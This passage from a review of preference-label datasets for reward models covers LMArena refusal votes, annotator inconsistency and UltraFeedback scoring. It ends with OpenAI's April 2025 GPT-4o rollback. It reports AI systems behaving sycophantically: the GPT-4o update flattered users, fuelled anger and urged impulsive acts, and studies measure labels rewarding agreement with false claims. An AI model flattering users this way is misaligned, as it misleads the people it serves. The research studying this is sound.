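2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses, for example "uses emojis". To test the description, another model applies it to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the feature only if those judgments correlate significantly with its measured strength.
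3. For each remaining feature, a regression estimates how it relates to the label:

Pr(A picked) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ).

Here z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, ℓ is the difference in length, and β is the feature's estimated effect.

The first two steps don't use the labels. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between responses that people could have expressed a view on. PRISM and Community Alignment differed in their measurable preferences in the earlier comparison. The third step identifies expressed preferences, the features that predict which response people picked.

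The features capture much, but not all, of what is predictable in the labels. They score 0.672 on average at predicting the preferred response, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a reward model with three billion parameters. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. According to a model judge, 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the response pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

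The descriptions match the features only loosely. About 20 of the 32 features in each dataset passed the test in the second step, and the average correlation between description and feature was 0.33. Movva and colleagues recommend treating a description as a starting point and then reading the examples behind it.

They also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is right. Developers therefore can't use the method to check whether a dataset favours correct answers.

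### Where the datasets disagree

The table lists some of the expressed preferences that Movva and colleagues found. Each figure is the change in a response's predicted win rate when it shows the feature more strongly than its competitor, with length held constant. A change of −31 points means such a response wins roughly 34% of the time and loses 66%.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
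|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 points |
| Reddit | Makes a witty joke instead of giving advice | +3 points |
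| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

LMArena voters and HH-RLHF workers appear to disagree about refusals. Movva and colleagues found that in LMArena pairs with a strong refusal feature, one response typically refused a toxic request correctly while the other often complied, and people overwhelmingly voted for the one that complied. However, the results for the two datasets come from separately learned features and different prompts, so they don't measure how differently the two groups would judge the same pair.

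To compare the datasets more closely on jokes, the researchers gave a model judge the same description of a flippant joke and had it examine 10,000 random pairs from each. Flippant jokes raised a response's win rate in the Reddit and LMArena data and lowered it in HH-RLHF. The datasets also split on informality, which LMArena voters strongly favoured and PRISM annotators strongly disfavoured. Merging these datasets could cancel out the opposing preferences, or produce a reward model that scores jokes according to whether the prompt looks like a Reddit post.

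Chehbouni and colleagues found that confused non-answers make up nearly half of the chosen responses in the harmless part of HH-RLHF, yet Movva and colleagues found that deflecting lowers the win rate in HH-RLHF by 14 points. The findings probably differ because the second figure pools the helpful and harmless parts of the dataset. Nearly three quarters of the labels are about helpfulness, where a non-answer usually loses, and they outweigh the red-teaming pairs, where it often wins.

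The sustainability result shows the risk of reading features as values. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmental causes probably doesn't explain it. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject in general, including on questions where it is relevant.

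All of these figures are correlations. If responses that mention sustainability also tend to ignore the user's budget, the labels alone may not show which trait people disliked. The correlations are still useful to know, because a reward model can learn a feature that didn't cause people's choices.

### Flipping a thousand LMArena labels

Movva and colleagues tested whether the refusal feature was worth acting on. They swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in the LMArena pairs where it was strongest, trained a Llama-3.2-3B reward model on the relabeled data, and evaluated it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

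Trained on the original votes, the reward model got 8.9% of the safety questions right, while guessing would score 25%. After the researchers flipped 1,000 labels, its accuracy on those questions rose to 46.2%. Its accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and instruction-following, did not change significantly. The two LMArena releases held about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small fraction of the labels appears to account for much of the reward model's preference for unsafe answers.

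A score of 46.2% still means choosing wrongly more than half the time. The researchers did not train a policy on this reward, so the result doesn't show how often a chatbot trained with it would comply with harmful requests.

Without asking the voters to reconsider, the researchers replaced the voters' apparent preference with their own target objective. That replacement is sensible for a developer who wants a safe assistant, but the flipped labels are no longer evidence of what LMArena users like. Flipping by feature may also reverse some votes against refusals that were unnecessary.

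The same labels affect how people compare finished models, because LMArena ranks chatbots by these votes. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with flipped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

### Whether a label records a preference at all

Both audits assume that labellers had preferences to express. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people were asked the same political question at different times, their answers were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, which researchers call a non-attitude.

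Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever catches their attention. A label can also be a measurement artifact, such as a score from someone who misread the response. Only the remaining labels reflect a genuine preference, though it may be weak.

Researchers found 44 cases in PRISM in which one annotator had scored the same prompt and response at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The classifications are the researchers' interpretations, and they cover only inconsistent scores, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

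The second dataset was PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. Averages were often steadier. For a pair about how to find security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but the averages differed by only about one point. For a pair about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, however, the averages differed by 15 points.

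Collecting many labels per item would therefore remove some of this instability but not all of it.

#### What the filtering result means

The paper's most striking figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied on random prompts:

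inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size.

The more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. If their ratings are more valid, the less consistent annotators bias the data towards leniency, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people won't remove that bias.

But a high variance on this measure can also reflect large differences in severity between prompts on the same theme. Someone who rates a request for self-harm instructions at 100 and a question about prevention at 5 will have a high variance without contradicting themselves, while someone who rates everything about self-harm near 100 will look consistent. This could produce at least part of the link between consistency and severity.

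The 18.6% figure is good evidence that harm labels depend on which annotators are in the pool, but weak evidence that filtering improves the labels. In a simulation that drew five annotators at a time, using only the consistent half changed 17 majority labels, and using only the inconsistent half changed 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. Demographic and psychological traits did not usefully predict who was inconsistent, so a developer can't avoid inconsistent annotators by recruiting different kinds of people.

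The result also may not transfer to ordinary preference data. *PluriHarms* (2026), the paper that introduced the dataset, lists among its limitations that people rated prompts instead of model responses, and that all the annotators were in the United States and worked in English. Choosing between two concrete answers may be easier than giving a request a numerical harm rating.

Consistency checks cannot detect labellers who interpret the same criterion differently, which is the part of the critique most relevant to reuse. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. If each applies their own reading consistently, the labels record genuine preferences about three different things. Researchers would have to interview labellers or compare groups statistically to discover this. Someone who downloads the dataset years later usually can't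 interview the labellers, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that most widely used datasets lack even the repeated items needed for consistency checks.

### Agreeing with the user

Labels for helpfulness can also favour responses that agree with the user, whether or not the user is right. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model of the form

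P(A preferred) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where each φ is 1 if A shows the feature more, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and each α is the feature's weight.

This simple model correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses also had an advantage, other things being equal.

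Agreeing with a user is often right, however, as when the user says that Paris is the capital of France. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) therefore counts agreement as sycophancy only when it endorses a false belief that the user has signalled. Sharma and colleagues' feature for matching the user's views did not distinguish true views from false ones, so part of its weight could come from labellers rewarding correct answers.

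Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases by using a model to grade whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response endorsed it, on a scale from 0 to 6. The model's grades matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The figures below show how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

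| User's claim | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 points | +19.6 points | +3.3 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. In HH-RLHF, both responses agreed to the same degree in 40% of pairs. In about 59% of the rest, annotators chose the response that agreed more, consistent with the modest effect Sharma and colleagues found. In both HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference was weaker for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones.

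In LMArena the pattern was reversed, and voters favoured agreement most when the user's moral claim was invalid. As the stakes went from low to high, the preference for agreement rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in LMArena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. HH-RLHF looks slightly worse in the overall figures, so a developer worried about sycophancy would have more reason to avoid LMArena votes than those figures suggest.

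Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the labelling task accounts for some of the difference. LMArena visitors vote on answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF workers played the part of a user, and Community Alignment annotators took part in a project about diverse values. People may be more forgiving of flattery when they are the ones receiving it. But the datasets also contain different claims and responses, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task. Unlike Sharma and colleagues' estimates, these differences are not adjusted for other features of the responses.

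### Why labels don't settle what a trained model will do

Sharma and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising a policy against labels of this kind, using the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on human preferences. They optimised responses both by reinforcement learning and by picking the highest-scoring of many samples. Some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. The labels favoured both truthfulness and agreement, and reading them would not have shown which would have more influence on the responses in a given situation.

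The result also depended on how the researchers used the reward model. When they added text to its input in which the user asked for truthful answers, selecting responses by the new scores gave more truthful responses than selecting by the original scores. The reward model had learned something about truthfulness that its original scores did not fully reflect. An audit of the labels could not have revealed this, because the labels were the same in both cases.

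It is equally hard to infer a model's labels from its behaviour, because an assistant could become more sycophantic even if its human preference data had not changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 finished models a profile of the user just before the user's question. This raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points on average, without further training. They also trained a small Llama model with an automated judge. Scoring guides that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy produced about three points more inappropriate agreement than guides that played those values down.

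Audits are most useful for finding patterns that deserve a training experiment. For example, Community Alignment's labels penalise sustainability by 34 points on prompts where it is mostly irrelevant. A model trained on them might also give worse advice to someone asking how to cut their household emissions, but that depends on how the model generalises, and finding out requires training it and testing it on such questions.

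## Training experiments with labels borrowed from other activities

Developers can easily turn people's votes on forum answers or rival chatbots into preference labels, even though the voters are not trying to train an assistant. The strongest evidence for this practice comes from experiments that used such labels early in training and then switched to labels made for the target objective.

### Borrowed labels as a starting point

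Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, called this preference-model pretraining. They built pairs from three public sources:

- **Stack Exchange** supplied 5.8 million pairs. The better answer was the one with more upvotes on a logarithmic scale, with an extra point if the questioner had accepted it.
- **Reddit** supplied 1.1 million pairs of comments from selected forums. The better comment was the one with more upvotes.
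- **Wikipedia** supplied 1.4 million pairs, each a passage before and after an editor reverted suspected vandalism. The restored text was the better one.

The researchers trained reward models on these pairs, then fine-tuned them on small sets of target labels for seven tasks. One task was choosing the better summary, another was choosing the more plausible continuation of a passage, and the other five involved ethical judgments.

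With only 500 target pairs, pretraining on borrowed data clearly improved the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but it did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 target pairs, the large models still benefited, though less. The borrowed data often had little in common with the target task, so the models had evidently learned something general about telling better text from worse.

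This worked largely because of the order of training. If the researchers had pooled 5,000 target pairs with all 8.3 million borrowed ones, the target labels would have made up about 0.06% of the data. Instead, the final stage of training used only target labels. The borrowed labels affected only the starting point for that stage, and their influence shrank as the number of target labels grew. When training ends with borrowed labels, no later stage corrects a systematic difference between what they measure and the target objective.

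Fine-tuning probably corrects the standard a reward model learned from borrowed labels only for the kinds of pairs in the fine-tuning data. A model that learned from Reddit to score jokes highly, and was then fine-tuned on summaries, might still score jokes highly in conversation.

Borrowed rankings can hurt accuracy even when they are used only as a starting point. Askell and colleagues got better results when they converted each pair into two simpler comparisons. If A had beaten B, the model learned to score A higher with the tag "good" than with the tag "bad", and B higher with "bad" than with "good". It therefore learned to tell good texts from bad ones without learning to rank texts against each other. After fine-tuning on 500 target pairs, this version was about five points more accurate than the version trained on rankings, and two points more accurate after fine-tuning on 5,000.

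Askell and colleagues suspected that models had to unlearn the borrowed ranking when the target task ranked things differently. To test this, they put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order, pretrained models on versions of it scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, and fine-tuned each model on the original order. The more scrambled the pretraining order was, the more fine-tuning data the model needed. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, pretraining was worse than no pretraining.

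The method also relied on training the models to predict the text of the better response in each comparison. Without this, pretraining helped when target pairs were scarce but eventually left models less accurate than those with no pretraining. Askell and colleagues suggest that comparisons alone taught the models trivial features, such as length.

### One algorithm, fourteen datasets

Many developers have no second set of labels to fine-tune on, so the borrowed ones determine what the policy learns. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Tülu 2 13B, a model based on Llama 2, separately on each of 14 versions of public preference data. The table gives scores for eight of them. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that prompt models to repeat common falsehoods, measures truthfulness. XSTest and a test for toxic text measure safety.

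| Training data | Pairs | Truthfulness | Coding | Safety | Instruction following | Average of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 56.6 | 45.1 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Reddit and Stack Exchange votes (SHP-2) | 500,000 | 62.2 | 40.3 | 90.4 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
| Stack Exchange votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 39.6 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 20,465 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
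| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 34,269 | 56.7 | 37.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |
| HH-RLHF | 158,530 | 65.6 | 43.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer (human ratings of several qualities) | 9,270 | 60.3 | 46.5 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 60,908 | 67.6 | 46.5 | 92.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| UltraFeedback, averaged scores | 60,908 | 69.3 | 45.9 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |

Training on votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, raised instruction-following scores by more than six points but lowered safety scores by 24 to 34 points. The drop in safety fits the preference against refusals that Movva and colleagues later found in LMArena votes.

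Training on half a million pairs labeled by Stack Exchange votes made the model more truthful but lowered its coding score by more than five points, even though Stack Exchange includes the programming site Stack Overflow. Training on 6,949 pairs from PRM800K, a dataset of graded solutions to mathematics problems, raised the model's reasoning score from 47.8 to 49.7 but lowered its truthfulness score from 56.6 to 54.7.

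The datasets differ in size, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. In a second comparison, Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs, the size of UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF's truthfulness score fell from 65.6 to 60.0. Stack Exchange's fell from 67.4 to 56.2, slightly below the starting model's, so the forum votes had improved truthfulness only when used in very large numbers.

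Preference datasets also differ in their prompts and responses. To test whether the quality of the models that wrote the responses matters, Ivison and colleagues trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts with responses from only the strongest, middling or weakest models. The average scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so it seems to have mattered little, at least within this dataset.

Training on the 2023 Arena votes lowered the safety score to 67.3 with DPO but only to 79.4 with PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. On each of the four other datasets tested with both algorithms, the two safety scores differed by less than a point.

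### How UltraFeedback turns four scores into one

UltraFeedback, the best dataset in that comparison, contains no human labels. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects, using written criteria for each. The averaged version of the dataset combines them as

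score = (instruction-following + truthfulness + honesty + helpfulness) / 4.

Developers typically label the answer with the highest average score "chosen" and one with a lower average "rejected". The label doesn't show which aspects the chosen answer scored higher on. In an invented example, a detailed biography that includes a prize its subject never won scores 5, 2, 3 and 5 on four aspects, averaging 3.75. A short, accurate biography scores 3, 5, 4 and 2, averaging 3.5. The biography with the false prize is labeled "chosen", so a developer who reused the label to train for truthfulness would reward the less accurate answer.

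The "overall" version uses a different score, which GPT-4 gave when it wrote a critique of each answer. For this score, GPT-4 answered a general question and scored each answer separately. For the aspect ratings used in the other version, it answered four specific questions and scored the four answers to a prompt together, which Cui and colleagues point out may have kept its scoring more consistent.

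Some of the overall scores were also wrong. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found answers that had the top score of 10 but a scathing critique. It had identified about 2,000 such cases when it switched to the averaged scores. The switch changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts, but the known faults affected only about 3%, so most of the changes must have other causes.

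| Test | Averaged scores | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, reward-model accuracy on four sets of human labels | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Cui and colleagues, accuracy on WebGPT alone | 65.2% | 62.0% |
| Ivison and colleagues, average policy score | 61.0 | 60.3 |
| Argilla, win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval | 91.4% | 90.6% |
| Argilla, score out of 10 on the chat benchmark MT-Bench | 7.30 | 7.34 |

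The averaged scores did slightly better in most of these tests, but the differences are small given how many labels changed. Many of the changed labels may have compared answers of similar quality, or scores on general chat benchmarks may barely change when the labels measure something different. The versions also differ in too many ways to tell whether asking about separate aspects is better than asking for an overall judgment.

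GPT-4's scores were not obviously worse than one person's labels. On 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and three test sets, GPT-4 agreed with three student annotators about 60% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time. Chance agreement was 33% because ties counted as a third option.

Safety is not among the four aspects rated in UltraFeedback, and Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations. *Helpful or Safe?* compared the dataset's labels on 500 pairs with the results of three automated scorers. Two general reward models matched the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained on safety labels matched them on only 45.2%, just enough below 50% to be statistically significant. This suggests that the labels are nearly useless as a measure of safety. It is only weak evidence that they favour unsafe answers, because ordinary prompts contain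 little that is relevant to a safety scorer.

An aspect can also reward or penalise behaviour that its name does not suggest. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) gives its judge an honesty template that counts refusing to answer as a sign of uncertainty. The judge must assess whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness, so a model that is able to explain how to make a poison but refuses could get a lower honesty score.

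### Truthfulness labels and political statements

People are more likely to agree on what is true than on what is good, so labels about facts might seem safer to reuse than labels about quality. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models to score true statements above false ones, then tested them on political opinions.

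The researchers trained Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on each of four datasets: TruthfulQA, science questions, claims about Wikipedia topics, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by language models. They repeated every run on five different splits of the data. For the test, GPT-3.5 wrote 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length.

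Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The gap usually grew with model size. It also varied by topic. Left-leaning statements scored higher on labour unions and energy, and right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues tested the most obvious explanation, that the training data contained political claims, by searching for such claims with keywords and checking the matches by hand. About 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of each other dataset was political, and they removed this material before the training runs described above. A separate check of 1,000 examples per dataset with GPT-3.5 also found very little political content.

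They then tested whether wording could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a reward model could score both lower because of those words rather than their meaning. The researchers trained a simple model using only short sequences of words. Its lean resembled that of the larger models on the generated facts, so wording may explain that result, but there was no clear match on the other three datasets.

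These checks leave other explanations open. Pythia learned associations between facts and politics before it was trained on any truthfulness labels, and fine-tuning may have brought them out. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements more persuasively or included more factual claims in them. Training the same models on labels unrelated to truth would help show whether the truthfulness labels were responsible.

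The result shows a risk in reusing a narrow label, because the reward model also scores opinions that are neither true nor false. Those scores depend on whatever the model happened to associate with truth, and testing its accuracy on factual questions does not show whether that association is sensible. Fulay and colleagues did not train a policy on these rewards, so they did not test whether the lean would carry over to a chatbot.

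### How developers choose a mixture

Developers of current open reward models mix human labels, model scores and pairs made for the purpose, and mostly choose between mixtures by benchmark results. The preference data for the open model Tulu 3 is an early example. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes starting with about 116,000 pairs, adding sources one at a time, and choosing the mix that had the highest average score on development tests and also did well on targeted skills. Most of these trials used the 8-billion-parameter model.

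Tulu 3's prompts come from many sources, but its labels share one set of criteria, which at least reduces conflicts between labelling questions. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), GPT-4o rated the responses on the same four aspects used in UltraFeedback.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) uses a more varied mixture. Its 82,000 pairs include human judgments from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, along with generated pairs in which a strong model wrote the bad response and a weaker one wrote the good response. This pairing is meant to stop the reward model from simply favouring the stronger writer. One method gives the strong model a slightly different prompt, so that its answer is off topic. The label then comes from how the response was made, whereas a HelpSteer label comes from someone comparing two finished responses.

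Newer mixtures often build on older ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reuses part of a dataset of 80,000 pairs that the company Skywork released in 2024. *EnGRICH* (2026) follows the same design for its own 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which come from HelpSteer3 and have critiques written by people. The full set covers general help, mathematics, code, safety, instruction-following and writing. These categories describe what the prompts are about, not what the labellers were asked.

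A mixture can also be less diverse than its list of sources suggests. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) pools six datasets, but two are versions of UltraFeedback, and those two supply 89% of the 24,806 pairs in its final test set, before the removal of repeated prompts. One of the paper's checks treats them as a single family, which accounts for their shared origin but doesn't test whether the scoring questions conflict.

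In 2024 Ivison and colleagues found that better benchmark scores may not reliably lead to better policies, so choosing by benchmark may not be enough. They compared a reward model trained on UltraFeedback alone with one trained on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, HH-RLHF, Stack Exchange, PRM800K and Nectar, a dataset with synthetic labels. They then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO.

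| Reward model | RewardBench score | Policy's grade-school maths | Policy's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The mixture raised the smaller reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard benchmark, by almost 19 points, but the policy did not improve. The average scores are too close to show that mixing was harmful. The drop in maths with the 70B reward model is larger and more surprising, because the researchers had added PRM800K specifically for maths.

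Cui and colleagues' results suggest that a mixture of datasets can look better than it is when the test sets come from the same sources as the training data. Adding three public datasets to UltraFeedback raised their reward model's accuracy by four to seven points on test sets from those three sources. On WebGPT, which they had not trained on, accuracy went only from 65.1% to 65.2%, so the extra labels had mostly taught the model to predict more labels of the same kind.

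### Whether scale and filtering make the source unimportant

Liu, Zeng and colleagues' *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) is the best case for ignoring where labels came from. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, kept 26 million after filtering, and trained reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. The best of these averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. It also scored 82.3% on helpfulness and 82.8% on harmlessness in the best-of-several test of the RMB benchmark. Strong models had tended to do well on one of these and worse on the other.

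These results are strong evidence that preference data of mixed origins can produce a good reward model. The amount of data does not explain them. In an earlier version of the project with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the model trained on the small initial dataset. After filtering, about 290,000 pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model. Adding 12 million public labels should have helped if their only problem were random error.

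The filtering also did much more than remove careless labels. For each pair in an initial set of up to a million, language models wrote a guideline for what a good response to the prompt should do. People checked some of the pairs against these guidelines, and language models judged others using the human decisions as examples. Reward models trained on the results then screened the remaining millions of pairs, and language models judged those where a reward model disagreed with the original label.

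The filter therefore replaced the original labelling questions with Skywork's own standard. The clearest example is an experimental version of the model, which also used pairs from the 14 million that the filter had discarded, with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped. Its average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Keeping a label when the new judges agree with it and reversing it when they disagree is close to ignoring the original label, so the 40 sources mainly contribute prompts and responses.

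Another experiment shows how much the new standard depended on what annotators had to work with. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had the same people label three similar sets of pairs, each under different conditions, then trained a reward model on each set. The starting model averaged 71.0.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
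| Also the guideline and other notes on the pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and rules for checking | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before this relabelling, models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gap between the first two rows could be mostly chance, but the third row stands out. In a related test, filtering by language models alone gained only 0.1 points. "Quality" here came largely from careful new human judgments, and people usually reuse labels to avoid that expense.

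The Skywork data also suit a single standard unusually well. Information-seeking and coding make up 73% of the data, and about three quarters of the pairs are objective under the researchers' classification. People asked to choose the more helpful, more accurate or better answer to a coding question will often pick the same one. Only 6.2% of pairs were highly controversial, so an average score would hardly change if the filter mishandled them.

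Liu, Zeng and colleagues look for conflicts, and mention annotator groups with different preferences as one cause. Their pipeline directs extra labelling to pairs like those the reward model gets wrong. Of these mixtures, theirs probably comes closest to testing for conflicting labelling questions, but it checks each label against the Skywork standard and doesn't compare the sources' instructions with each other. It would flag a vote for a joke as an error without establishing whether the voter had been asked for the funniest answer.

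The researchers found that their combined method agreed with human judgments on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. They acknowledge that following set guidelines may miss minority preferences. They also acknowledge that for some subjective pairs it is often impossible to say which response is better, but the filtered labels still mark one as preferred.

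## Reports from deployed systems

Developers sometimes publicly explain how feedback that measured one thing shaped a product meant to do another. These accounts lack experimental controls, but most describe models that many people used. The best documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released and withdrew the update within a week in April 2025.

### Thumbs-up and the GPT-4o update

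ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. They aren't told what to judge, so a thumbs-up may mean that the answer was correct, funny or comforting. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT added a reward signal based on these clicks. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight given to each signal affects the model's behaviour. The company believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

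OpenAI still considers the clicks useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. They are reasonable for finding failures but don't reliably show which of two acceptable answers serves the user better. For example, someone who has just described a rash plan may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises it. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, the same tendency that audits found in helpfulness labels.

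The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

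The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. Its results generally looked good in offline evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In a small A/B test, which gave some users the new model and others the old one, people seemed to like the new model. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. No deployment test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

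The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it partly repeated the measurement used to train the update. OpenAI scores these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on that feedback will do well in a test that counts it.

The only warning came from some of the experienced staff whom OpenAI asks to talk to each new model before launch. They reported that this model "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable test results, and launched the model because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

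#### Other possible causes

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the update, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have made the model sycophantic. Besides the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the update included fresher training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use stored information about a user. As an invented example, suppose the old training favours a candid answer over a flattering one by one point, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. The candid answer stays ahead after any one or two of the changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points after all three, so testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

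OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. A later experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes memory a plausible contributor, because showing models a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement without further training.

OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes adjustments meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Some of the change in tone was therefore intended, which may be another reason testers who noticed it did not treat it as a fault. Neither account reports what the update would have done without the thumbs signal, so the size of the signal's contribution is unknown.

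#### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

These changes mostly improve the chance of catching a bad model. The first account also proposed changing the reward itself by revising how OpenAI collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This should help where people come to regret an answer they liked at first. It would help less where they never find out that the answer was wrong, because long-term feedback would still measure satisfaction rather than accuracy.

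### InstructGPT's two sets of priorities

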